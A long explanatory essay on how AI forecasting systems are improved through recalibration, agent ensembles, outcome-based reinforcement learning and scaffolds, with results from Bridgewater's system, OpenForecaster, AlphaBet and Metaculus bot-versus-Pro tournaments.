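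One reason they might is that models hedge. When o3 forecast whether a swimming record would survive the month, it reached 98% and then "shaved" this to 97% in case something unexpected happened. The researchers suspect that this habit comes from training on human ratings.

The other reason applies to any forecasters, not only language models. Averages of forecasts based on different information are often too cautious, even if each forecaster is well calibrated. Suppose two agents start at 50%, and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that moves it to 70%. Someone who had seen both pieces would multiply the odds and arrive at 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 70%.

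The human results suggest that this second reason matters. When the researchers applied the formula to the superforecasters' median, the best value of a was 1.72, nearly the value they had used for their own system. The best value for the AI system was higher, at 2.27, which may reflect the models' extra hedging. If part of the benefit comes from combining forecasts, recalibration will still be needed as models improve.

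Recalibration also moved the AI system from slightly behind the superforecasters' unadjusted median to slightly ahead of it. Recalibrating both is a fairer comparison, and the AI system still led, even with the value of a that worked best for the superforecasters.

Metaculus found a larger gain when it applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025. Brier scores improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. ForecastBench's best models took about a year to improve by 0.016, although the two tests use different questions. Many of the Metaculus bots ran weaker models, which probably had larger calibration errors to correct.

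A correction fitted to one set of questions may not suit another. When the Bridgewater researchers fitted the formula to an older collection of questions, their ForecastBench score was 0.1104, and they kept only a little over half of the gain. A logarithmic score like Metaculus's also penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Moving a forecast from 95% to 99.4% gains 4.5 points if the event happens and loses about 211 if it doesn't. Understandably, bot makers disagreed about this step in Metaculus's spring 2026 survey.

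### The backtest and the live test

The full system scored 0.1076 and the superforecasters scored 0.1110, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.15). On 1,610 harder questions from busy prediction markets, the system scored 0.1258 and the market price scored 0.1106.

Much of the system's accuracy came from searching. On the ForecastBench questions, without the supervisor or recalibration, it scored 0.1230 with no search, 0.1174 with three queries written in advance, and 0.1140 when the agents chose their own queries. A second search provider gave worse results, 0.1217 with the prewritten queries and 0.1182 with the agents' own, so the provider mattered slightly more than who chose the queries. Agents that chose their own queries could also run more than three, which let them use more compute.

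This was a backtest, so the researchers measured leakage. A model flagged suspicious search results, and the researchers checked 502 results by hand to see how often the model was wrong. They estimate about 1.65% of all search results contained information from after the forecast date. In one case, a search limited to July 2024 returned a share price from July 2025 because the web page displayed a live price.

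Leakage probably didn't produce the tie. In one version of the system, the researchers replaced the forecast with 50% on every question that had five or more flagged results, and the Brier score rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. But the leakage rate depends on which model does the searching. When they ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on the prediction-market questions, 17% of its searches leaked, which affected 57% of the questions. It also appeared to be the best forecaster.

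The researchers also ran the system on open markets in August 2025, where leakage was impossible. On the 64 markets that had closed by August 26, the system scored 0.1002 and the market price scored 0.1111, but that is too few questions to show which was more accurate. Without search, the system scored 0.3609, much worse than answering 50% every time. Markets that close within days often depend on recent news, and o3's training data ended more than a year earlier.

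With the supervisor removed, the pipeline did worse on the 1,610 market questions with the newer GPT-5 (a score of 0.1412) than with o3 (0.1242). That difference is larger than the combined effect of averaging, supervision and recalibration on ForecastBench.

### Bigger teams and different models

The ten agents are copies of one model, whereas Metaculus tested teams of different bots, some much better than others. It formed the teams from the top of its spring 2026 bot ranking and compared each team's combined forecast with the Pros'. The best bot alone scored −4.51, where zero would mean a tie. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and the team of four did best. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten bots and levelled off at around fifty.

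The differences among the small teams are well within the noise, so they don't show that four is the best team size. The decline in large teams is clearer, and it probably happened because each new member was a weaker forecaster than the last. *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking Bots Are Closing the Gap* reports that in late 2024 the top bot by itself did better than any larger team. The top bot had a peer score of 13.2, and no other bot in the top ten exceeded 8.8.

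A little algebra shows when a weaker partner is worth having. Suppose two unbiased forecasters have errors with correlation r, and the weaker one's typical error is c times as large as the stronger one's. Their average beats the stronger forecaster alone if

c² + 2rc < 3.

The partner's typical error can be at most 5% larger if r is 0.9, and at most 30% larger if r is 0.5. A weaker partner can therefore be more useful than a better one if its mistakes overlap less with the first forecaster's.

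The forecasting company Mantic found this pattern with real models. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes how Mantic searched for the best combination of five forecasts on Metaculus questions from spring 2025. The winning combination had one forecast each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and two from an open-weight model that Mantic had trained on resolved questions. Grok 4 was the hardest to replace, followed by Mantic's own model. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were both accurate, but their forecasts were so similar that combining them added little accuracy.

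Every candidate team had five forecasts, so the mixture didn't win by taking more samples. But Mantic seems to have chosen the mixture on the same questions it used for scoring, so the exact proportions may not work as well on new ones.

The Bridgewater system's forecasts on the market questions were clearly worse than the market price, but a mixture of one-third system and two-thirds market scored 0.106, better than either. *rTaste* (2026), a test of AI research agents, includes a similar result. The agents designed small experiments and forecast events connected with them, with a Brier score of 0.192. The average of six other forecasts, from models that saw only the research paper the agent had started from and the agent's registered plans, scored better, at 0.179.

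Telling one model to play several characters has mostly given disappointing results. Metaculus tried it in one bot and in a small experiment with 30 questions, and saw little or no improvement. *Automated Oracle*, by the blogger accelxr, describes a 2025 study in which Schoenegger and colleagues tested 38 prompts, some of which told the model that it was a superforecaster. After a correction for the number of tests, no prompt gave a significant gain, although asking how often an event happens in similar cases seemed to help a little. Giving a model a new character changes how it writes but doesn't give it new knowledge or articles to draw on.

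Agents' errors should overlap less if each agent follows a different line of research. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026), a planner splits the question into a few angles, a separate agent researches each one, and another model combines their reports.

### Comparisons at equal cost

Ten agents and a supervisor use more than ten times as much compute as one agent. A fair test would give the single agent the same amount of compute, but the Bridgewater researchers didn't run one. Studies of other tasks suggest that matching compute matters a great deal.

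In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) reanalysed nine studies of systems whose agents exchange messages. In 123 comparisons, the agents beat a single answer from one model. When the single model could answer several times and take a vote, the agents lost their advantage in 53 of those comparisons. Across all comparisons with repeated answers or a matched budget, the communicating agents were about four percentage points less accurate on average. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this average probably understates the accuracy of such systems.

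Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new experiment in which five copies of a small Llama model debated multiple-choice questions for three rounds. The debate used as many tokens as about 22 separate answers. Its answers were right 56.7% of the time, compared with 58.1% for voting among separate answers that used a similar number of tokens, a difference that was not statistically significant. But all five debaters ended with the same wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers, which is another reason not to take agreement as a sign of accuracy.

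A simple model in the same paper shows why debate may help strong models less. In each round, a wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability u, and a right agent switches to a wrong one with probability v. Over many rounds, accuracy moves towards u/(u + v). If u is 0.2 and v is 0.1, that limit is 67%, so debate helps agents that start at 50% and hurts agents that start at 80%.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026), one of the nine studies in the reanalysis, compares single agents and multi-agent systems given the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require several linked facts. With 1,000 tokens, a single agent averaged 41.8% accuracy, while debate, the best of the five multi-agent designs, averaged 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens the gap almost vanished, at 42.6% and 42.0%. With only 100 tokens, too few for either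 to reason usefully, most of the multi-agent designs did better on average than the single agent. Agents working in sequence also did better than the single agent when the researchers badly corrupted the text, for instance by replacing 70% of it with random words.

Tran and Kiela explain their result with a theorem from information theory. A message that an agent writes about a text can't contain more information about the answer than the text does. The theorem assumes that the single agent has all the evidence and uses it perfectly. Neither is true of a forecaster working from repetitive and partly irrelevant news. Agents that search separately also find different articles, so together they may know more than any one of them.

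The Bridgewater supervisor fits this exception because it brings in new evidence. It would probably still improve the forecast more than extra copies of the same agent using the same compute. The formula for averaging samples implies that ten forecasts already give 90% of the possible gain. Averaging the first ten lowered the score by 0.0042, so even an unlimited number of further copies could lower it by only about 0.0005 more. The supervisor lowered it by 0.0015, three times as much, if that gain is real. A single agent with ten times the search budget might still match the whole team.

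There is much weaker evidence that letting agents see one another's forecasts helps. When Goel and colleagues ran several copies of DeepSeek v3.2 together in FutureSim and showed them the group's combined forecast, the copies were slightly more accurate than agents working alone. But they were already ahead before they had seen any group forecast. Goel and colleagues suggest that the prompt may have caused this early lead by telling the copies that they were competing.

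Recalibration's benefit holds in any comparison at equal compute, because applying the formula takes almost none. Applied to the plain average, it lowered the Brier score by 0.0064, more than adding nine agents did.

### What better models may stop needing

These gains support the two views to different degrees. Averaging forecasts from copies of one model only adds compute. Using a supervisor to investigate disagreements, or choosing a team whose members make different errors, is a new procedure. Recalibration corrects a systematic error without adding compute or improving reasoning, and a developer could also remove that error in training.

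Some systematic errors seem to differ between models. The Bridgewater researchers corrected o3 for excessive caution. In FutureSim, GPT 5.5 was overconfident, and the same correction would have made that worse. In *rTaste*, GPT-6 Astra and three other models overestimated the probabilities of their events, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 underestimated theirs.

Correcting a lean towards Yes or No takes a second number, which multiplies the odds, because moving forecasts away from 50% can't fix it. If a model's forecasts are too high, for example, multiplying the odds by 0.8 lowers a 60% forecast to about 55%. A developer has to estimate this number from resolved questions and may have to do so again for every new model.

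Prompts meant to improve the model's reasoning have done worse than these simple corrections. In two rounds of automated prompt searches by Metaculus, prompts built around Bayesian updating did significantly worse than the others. Murphy's explicit Bayesian formula also did worse than the model's own judgment. Current models may already weigh evidence about as well as they can describe how to. If so, telling them to follow a textbook procedure only hinders them.

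## Experiments that train models on real outcomes

Developers can retrain a model to make better forecasts, rather than only correcting its forecasts afterward with a recalibration formula. Outcome-based training uses questions that were settled after the model's knowledge cutoff, so the answers aren't in its training data. The model forecasts each question several times, usually with some news articles in its prompt, and a program scores each attempt against the outcome. The developer then adjusts the model's weights to make the reasoning behind the better-scoring attempts more likely.

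Most of these experiments use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each attempt's reward with the average reward for all attempts at the same question. Suppose a model forecasts a budget vote four times, the evidence supports a 70% chance that the budget passes, and the reward is the negative of the Brier score.

| Forecast | Reward relative to average if the budget passes | Reward relative to average if it fails | Average over many such votes |
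|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 |
| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 |
| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 |
| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 |

If the budget passes, training on this one question moves the model towards answering 90%, which is too high. Failures are rarer but move the model more strongly in the other direction, so over many similar questions the training favours an answer of 70%. The training therefore needs thousands of questions.

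Standard GRPO, which became popular for training models on mathematics, also divides these numbers by the standard deviation of the four rewards. In this example, that would shrink the large penalties after a failure and make 90% the most encouraged answer. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) report this effect in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. With the division, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many at exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without it. A developer therefore can't just add forecasting questions to a standard mathematics recipe, but only needs to remove the division.

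*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes an early approach by Halawi and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned a model on written reasoning that had led to better Brier scores than the crowd's forecast. The model learned to imitate this reasoning, without reinforcement learning. But a single forecast can beat the crowd by luck, and a model trained only to imitate successes doesn't learn from the attempts that went badly.

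### OpenForecaster

Some of the researchers who later built FutureSim trained OpenForecaster-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They wanted training questions that a model would rarely get right by luck, because bad reasoning still leads to the right answer on a yes-or-no question about half the time, and training then reinforces that reasoning. So they had one model write open-ended questions from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister, and had another model check them.

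| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Three questions written from each of 248,321 articles | 744,963 |
| Passed a check for validity | 295,274 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Leaked answers removed | 150,500 |
| Numeric answers removed | 62,279 |
| Resolved after January 1, 2024 | 52,183 |

Over 40% of the questions chosen as the best from their article contained the answer. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on 30,000 questions with the leaked answers removed improved its forecasts, and training on just 10,000 questions that had passed every filter improved them more.

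The researchers also compared three rewards for a model that names one answer and gives it a probability. Under the Brier reward, which works like FutureSim's skill score, a correct answer at 10% confidence earns 0.19 and a wrong one loses 0.01. If 10% of such guesses are right, they earn 0.01 on average, barely more than the zero for answering "Unknown" at 0% confidence. After training with this reward, the model answered "Unknown" to about 40% of the questions.

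The researchers then added one point for every correct answer. This raises the reward for a correct guess at 10% confidence to 1.19, and the average reward for such guesses to 0.11. The model answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time, and its accuracy rose without its Brier score getting worse. The extra point doesn't encourage overconfidence because it is the same whatever probability the model gives. The third reward, for accuracy alone, made the model so overconfident that its Brier score fell below zero.

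The final test used 302 questions from May to August 2025, drawn from news outlets not in the training set. OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, a model about fifteen times its size. It also named the right answer more often than Qwen3-235B, but less often than some other large models. On 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, it beat DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick but did clearly worse than gpt-oss-120b.

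OpenForecaster therefore did best on the type of question that made up nearly all of its training. In a separate experiment, training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 20,000 open-ended questions did not improve it on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions, and training it on 20,000 yes-or-no questions hardly improved it on open-ended ones. The model seems to learn partly how to answer a particular kind of question. Its calibration did carry over, though, to tests of general knowledge and science unrelated to forecasting.

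The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B on progressively larger subsets of the data, and its accuracy and Brier score kept improving. Training raised its accuracy by about 25 percentage points, above that of Qwen3-235B. But they chose this Llama model because it had not yet had any reinforcement learning, so part of the improvement may come from learning to reason before answering. A current reasoning model would probably gain less.

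### Small trained models against large untrained ones

Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 on 10,000 questions from Polymarket and 100,000 generated by a program. They then tested it on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. The median of seven forecasts from the trained model had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the model before training, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market price. The trained system closed about two-fifths of the original model's gap to the market.

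A version trained on only the 10,000 Polymarket questions scored 0.199. The better result came from both adding data and combining seven forecasts, so it doesn't show how much the extra data helped.

The effect of size is easier to judge within one family of models. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on outcomes, which improved its Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. It then beat Qwen3-235B, which has seven times as many parameters but did not have this training, so for this family outcome-based training helped more than a sevenfold increase in size.

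Mantic trained a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, on about 10,000 questions asking whether something would happen before a given date. Mantic's research agents had already collected news on each question, and the model had a tool for combining several scenarios of when the event might happen. Thinking Machines, whose training service Mantic used, published the results as baseline scores, a logarithmic scale on which always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. In a backtest on Metaculus questions from spring 2025, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. That is like raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 65% to 69%.

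Without the research and the tool, training added only 3 points, and the trained model never caught up with the untrained model that had both.

Mantic's result may be somewhat inflated. The training questions ran until December 2025, and some came after the test questions, so the model could have learned facts that hinted at the test answers. Turtel and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2025 experiment by testing only on forecasts dated after the last training question had resolved.

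Newer models can still improve with this kind of training. In Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, training on just 1,024 prediction-market questions improved the Brier score of Qwen3.8-27B from 0.200 to 0.171 and that of GLM-5.3 from 0.205 to 0.153. The size of each gain is uncertain, because the test had only 256 questions and GLM's score moved by as much as 0.035 between consecutive checks.

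### Training a model to search

In the experiments described so far, the developers chose the articles in advance, so the model could learn to use evidence better but not to find it. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead let GLM-4.5-Air search a dated news archive during training and rewarded it for its final forecast. They also created 3,965 training tasks from 1,028 events by asking about each event on several dates.

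The table gives Brier scores on two sets of questions from March to May 2026. Many questions had more than two possible answers, so these scores can go up to 2 and can't be compared with the earlier scores.

| System | Forecast-Dojo | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| The same model in Murphy's scaffold | 0.671 | 0.592 |
| Trained with OpenForecaster's method | 0.765 | 0.583 |
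| AlphaBet, one date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| AlphaBet, several dates per event | 0.626 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort, no added training | 0.624 | 0.497 |

Training improved GLM-4.5-Air more than Murphy's scaffold did, so developers may do better to train good habits into a model than to impose them with a scaffold. On the first set, training with OpenForecaster's method gave worse results than no training. Ye and colleagues think this is because the method teaches a model to rely on articles that someone else has chosen. In their test, the model made 12.4 tool calls per forecast before this training and 8.3 after it.

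The last row favours the compute view. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released about seven months after GLM-4.5-Air, was at least as good as the best trained version without any of Ye and colleagues' forecasting training. The two models differ in many other ways, but waiting for a better general model would have worked just as well as the training.

To find out what training had taught the model, Ye and colleagues saved the articles it found before and after training, then had several models forecast from each set without searching. The articles found after training improved every model's score, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities more accurately, which reduces judgment error.

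The trained model was also ahead by 0.035 when neither model had any articles. More than half of its advantage may therefore have come from better default behavior, such as giving less extreme probabilities. A recalibration formula might have provided some of that benefit without training.

*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) also let a model search during training, with much weaker results. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen model finished just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 on 265 Polymarket questions, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256. But answering 50% every time would have scored 0.250, and the market price scored 0.189. Training reduced the model's calibration error by 31% and raised the share of questions it answered from 79% to 100%. It was still not a useful forecaster on these questions, and neither was Opus without the market price.

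### Live results

Lightning Rod Labs, the company where Turtel works, has entered its outcome-trained models in live tests, where leakage isn't a concern. On July 6, 2026, its Foresight-v3, which runs on a single graphics processor, ranked fourth on ForecastBench's Tournament leaderboard, according to Lightning Rod Labs (2026). It had a Brier Index of 67.7, compared with 69.3 for the superforecasters' median.

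That ranking doesn't show how much of the score came from training rather than from searches or market prices. Prophet Arena, a live test run by researchers at the University of Chicago, gives every model the same information, so its results are more useful here. Lightning Rod Labs' *How we built the number 1 AI forecaster* reports that Foresight-v3 reached first place there, ahead of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. This is probably the best live evidence that outcome-based training can make a small model forecast as well as much larger ones.

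An earlier live test was less conclusive. Lightning Rod Labs' *Prediction Market Betting* reports that the company's Foresight-32B scored 0.199 on 251 Polymarket questions and GPT-5 scored 0.207. A slightly larger gap of 0.010 was not statistically significant in Turtel and colleagues' 2025 backtest, even with five times as many questions. The two models in the live test differed much more in calibration error, which was 6.0% for Foresight-32B and 16.1% for GPT-5.

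But a small model isn't always cheap to use. Lightning Rod Labs' *Foresight V4* reports that the next version, at medium reasoning effort, costs about as much per forecast as GPT-5. Some of that version's accuracy may therefore come from inference compute.

### A new signal or more training

These experiments used very little training compute. OpenForecaster's final run took about 1,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each of which can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second in this kind of training, for a total of less than 4 × 10^21 operations. A run of 10^26 operations, the level that Kaplan says most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below, is more than 25,000 times larger. Making such a run 0.004% longer would not noticeably improve the model's forecasts, so the gains must come from what OpenForecaster was trained on, which supports the methods view.

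Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, write more cautiously that the results suggest, but do not establish, that a well-designed reward can partly make up for a smaller model. One reason for caution is that the trained models all began as general models, which had already taken far more compute to produce than the forecasting training did. They were also open-weight models, most of them well behind the best commercial ones at the time, so the experiments don't show how much a frontier model would gain.

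Defenders of the compute view can also point out that the gains grow with more data and training. *We should be scaling RL on forecasting*, a LessWrong post, argues that noisy outcomes don't prevent this. A model learning to predict text is also penalised for some good predictions, such as when the next word contains a typo, but these errors average out over enough examples. If frontier developers added forecasting questions to their existing reinforcement learning, outcome-based training would become part of ordinary scaling.

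But there is limited evidence that this training keeps helping at larger scales. Mantic continued training after its model reached 45.8 and saw no further improvement. In *Forecasting with RL*, most of the gain came during the first pass through the questions. Turtel and colleagues used each question only once because repeating questions caused severe overfitting, in which a model memorises past answers instead of learning to forecast. OpenForecaster went through its questions five times, so repetition isn't always harmful. Still, to use much more compute on this training, a developer will probably need many more questions.

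### The supply of resolved questions

A training question has to resolve after the model's knowledge cutoff and before training starts. When a developer switches to a model with a later cutoff, many old questions become useless because the model may already know the answers. People also write too few questions, and mostly about a few subjects. The OpenForecaster researchers note that US politics is overrepresented on all the main platforms, as are cryptocurrency prices on Polymarket and sport on Kalshi.

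Programs can write forecasting questions in large numbers. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that generates about 2,047 questions a day, or roughly 750,000 a year, and trains a model as the answers come in. Producing training questions this way is also inexpensive. The OpenForecaster training set cost about $2,200 to make.

Finding varied events with reliable answers is the harder problem. The OpenForecaster researchers discarded 93% of their generated questions. Reuters and the Associated Press don't allow automated collection of their articles, so all the training questions came from five outlets, with *Forbes* and the *Hindustan Times* supplying about three-quarters of the articles. Many questions can also depend on the same event. A model learns much less from a hundred questions about the consequences of one election than from a hundred about separate elections.

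Asking about the same event on several dates has the same limitation, because all the forecasts share one outcome. It still helped in Ye and colleagues' experiment, especially for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, where it improved the Brier score by 0.072. The model may have learned how much less certain to be when an event is further away.

Long-range questions are the scarcest. A developer has to wait five years for the answer to a five-year question, and by then the answer will probably be in any new model's training data. Outcome-based training can therefore teach a model a lot about the next few weeks or months but little about the next decade.

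A developer can avoid waiting for outcomes by rewarding good reasoning instead of accurate forecasts. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.2 grade each stage of a model's research on up to 15 criteria, such as whether the evidence justified a change in the forecast. They never gave the grader the outcome, and any stage with an invented fact got the lowest reward.

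On 126 live Polymarket questions, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 had a Brier score of 0.221 before any changes. A scaffold that kept a belief state improved this to 0.193, fine-tuning on examples of such research to 0.162, and training on the grades to 0.147. On 229 ForecastBench questions, the scaffold and the examples together made little difference (0.198 to 0.192), but training on the grades improved the score to 0.151. GPT-5.5 scored 0.184 on the same questions, though without the scaffold. A second model trained on the same grades with a different algorithm scored 0.176, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

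Chai and colleagues checked 150 forecasting attempts for mistakes and found that those with flawed reasoning picked the right outcome about as often as the others. They argue, partly for this reason, that outcomes are a poor guide to reasoning. The result may mean that luck hides bad reasoning, as they believe, or that the flaws they looked for don't do much harm to a forecast.

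## Live tournaments and surveys of bot makers

Live tournaments rule out leakage, but entrants differ in their models, searches, prompts and budgets at the same time. This makes it much easier to tell how good the best systems are than why.

### How Metaculus picks the two teams

Metaculus compares the Pros with a team of bots chosen by their scores on questions the Pros weren't given. If it chose the bots by their scores on the Pros' questions, some would make the team because they had been lucky on those questions. In spring 2026, Metaculus launched 327 questions and gave a random 100 of them to the Pros. It then ranked the bots by their total peer score on the other 227, and the top ten became the bot team.

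Metaculus chooses the Pros for their track record on the site and for explaining their forecasts clearly. A team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts on yes-or-no questions and an average of their probability distributions on numeric questions. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts.

This selection rule dates from the first quarter of 2025, and Wilson and Bash chose it before they knew the results. Earlier teams are less comparable. In the last quarter of 2024, for example, the bot "team" that Metaculus compared with the Pros was a single bot.

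### The scores against the Pros

The table gives the bot team's average head-to-head score, where a negative number means that the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 0.00001 |
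| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.247 (one-sided) |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (implied by the p-value) | 0.935 (two-sided) |

A score of −20 means that the bot team typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, for example 49% where the Pros gave 60%. With a score of −1.25, the bots would have given 59.3%.

The first four seasons show no improvement, although the models got better during that time. Metaculus points out that the intervals are so wide that the bots' true level could have been about −15 throughout. The 18.8-point change between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 is much harder to explain by chance, because it is about four times its standard error.

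In spring the bots also disagreed less with the Pros on individual questions. The intervals imply that the typical spread of scores across questions fell from about 42 points to about 18. Large misses lower a logarithmic score sharply, so the bots probably gained a lot just by making fewer of them. The Pros still did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The summer interval is wider again, so it's too early to say that the bots have stopped making large misses.

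Neither 2026 result shows that the teams are equal. With the spring season's spread, it would take about 840 shared questions for a true lead of 1.25 points to reach twice its standard error, and the Pros had 99. The summer result is compatible with a lead of six points for either side. Wilson also found that the change from spring to summer was far from significant (p = 0.784).

Individual Pros did better than you would expect from the team scores. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot. In summer only four did, though Pros took six of the top ten places. But the Pros could discuss each question, so an individual Pro's score includes some of the benefit of being on a team. A bot gets that benefit only when Metaculus combines its forecast with those of other bots.

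The spring result also varied by question type. The bot team scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions and −5.02 on the nine multiple-choice questions, but +3.47 on numeric questions. Bots have a small technical advantage when a numeric answer must be a whole number, such as how many aircraft Airbus delivers in a month. A program can put all its probability on whole numbers, while a person has to shape a curve on a screen. Metaculus converts such questions to a fairer format when it notices the problem, so this advantage probably explains only a little of the difference.

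Metaculus notes that the Pros use language models too, so a bot that ties with them in 2026 has matched skilled people who can consult AI, rather than a fixed standard of unaided human skill. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 people in which a GPT-4 Turbo assistant made human forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a separate seasonal contest in which people and bots forecast the same fifty or so questions. AI systems took the top two places in the Cup that ended in September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), this was the first time an AI had won.

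Mantic's system won, finishing ahead of 676 entrants. Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026) calls all of them superforecasters, but the Cup is open to anyone and most entrants answer only some of the questions. In the spring Cup, a plain bot running Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked 33rd among 1,130 people. Only 54 forecasters had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot also ranked 33rd among them. Finishing first therefore mostly means beating a few dozen regulars, some of whom are very good.

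Luck matters a lot in a contest this short. On August 20, the leaderboard that de Neufville published had Mantic in fifth place with 533 points, behind another bot, laertes, with 661. Over fifty questions, that gap is about 2.6 points per question. In the spring bot tournament, the 95% intervals for the top ten bots were about 8.5 points wide after nearly 300 questions. With fifty questions, they would be about 21 points wide, or about 10 either way. The Cup is scored somewhat differently, but a gap of 2.6 points is well within what luck could produce. Mantic overtook all four leaders in the last few weeks.

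Results also vary a lot from one season to the next. People won the top two places in the spring Cup, and a bot from Preseen came third. Astral Codex Ten reported that, partway through the summer Cup, only two people and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. One of Preseen's bots had fallen to 40th.

If ten equally good contenders included five AI systems, as the top ten did in August, the chance of AI systems taking both top places would be 5/10 × 4/9, or 22%. The September result could therefore have happened by chance even if the best bots and the best people were equally good, so it doesn't show that the bots have pulled ahead. De Neufville describes such results as closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests.

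### How much a scaffold adds

Metaculus's estimate that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of model progress comes from dividing the lead of the five best scaffolded bots over their plain counterpart in fall 2025, 5 to 11 points per question, by the models' usual gain of 0.9 points a month:

5 / 0.9 = 5.6 months and 11 / 0.9 = 12.2 months.

The midpoint, 8 points, gives 8.9 months.

All five bots and the plain bot ran GPT-5, so a better model can't explain the lead. The plain bot already had some scaffolding, since it used a news summary and combined five forecasts, so the 5 to 11 points come on top of whatever those two steps added.

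But Metaculus chose the five for scoring well, which makes them look better than they are. If thirty scaffolded bots were equally good and their average scores had a standard error of about 2.2 points, like those of the leading bots in spring, luck alone would make the top five appear about 3 points better than they were. Subtracting 3 points from the midpoint leaves 5 points, or between five and six months. That is close to Alexander's estimate that general models are six months behind specialised systems, though the figure of thirty bots is only an illustration.

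Using a single plain bot for comparison adds more uncertainty, because its luck, good or bad, shifts all five leads in the same direction. In spring, the interval around the best plain bot's average score was about 4 points either way. Metaculus could remove the selection bias with the method it already uses for the bot team, by picking the five best bots on half the questions and measuring their lead on the other half.

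The value of scaffolds may also have grown since then. Several people in the field told Astral Codex Ten that nine months was too low, and the contests with the Pros give this some support. From Q2 2025 to spring 2026, a little over nine months, the bot team gained 18.8 points on the Pros. At 0.9 points a month, better models would account for 8 or 9 of those. Better scaffolds might explain the other 10, but so might stronger entrants or a lucky season. The 18.8 is also uncertain by about 9 points either way.

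Tournament rankings are a less reliable guide. Metaculus's plain bots came 4th in Q3 2024, 6th in Q4 and 1st in Q1 2025. The best plain bot then dropped from 2nd of 96 to 14th of 134, and later to 18th of 173. A Metaculus bot with agentic search still came 10th in fall 2025, so spring 2026 was the first season in which no Metaculus bot reached the top ten.

This drop may overstate what scaffolds add, because the leading entrants in spring also used newer models than the best plain bot. Metaculus kept its own bots the same for the whole January-to-April season but let everyone else switch to new models as they came out. On the usual trend, a bot four months out of date by the end would have been about 3.6 points behind.

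The same ranking also shows that most scaffolds don't work very well. Outside developers entered 111 bots, and only 17 finished above the plain GPT-5.1 bot, which uses a 30-line prompt. The ranking uses total points, so some of the other 94 finished lower because they missed questions, and others ran weaker models. But a developer who spends weeks building a scaffold is still more likely than not to finish behind the plain bot.

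The winning bot, GreeneiBot2, averaged 18.9 peer-score points and used an elaborate scaffold. According to its maker, it runs several news and web searches in parallel, has a model read screenshots of the pages that will settle the question, and combines several forecasts. Metaculus repeats this description but does not attribute the result to any particular part of the scaffold.

A good scaffold helps partly by making a bot more reliable. The maker of nostreambot, the highest-placed open-source bot in spring, reported that it once lost 80 points on a single question because of a mistake with units, and about 150 points by missing ten questions. Other makers' bots have treated an open question as already settled and given a near-certain answer. Fixing such faults can raise a bot several places in the rankings, and a larger training run wouldn't fix all of them.

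### Choosing a search provider

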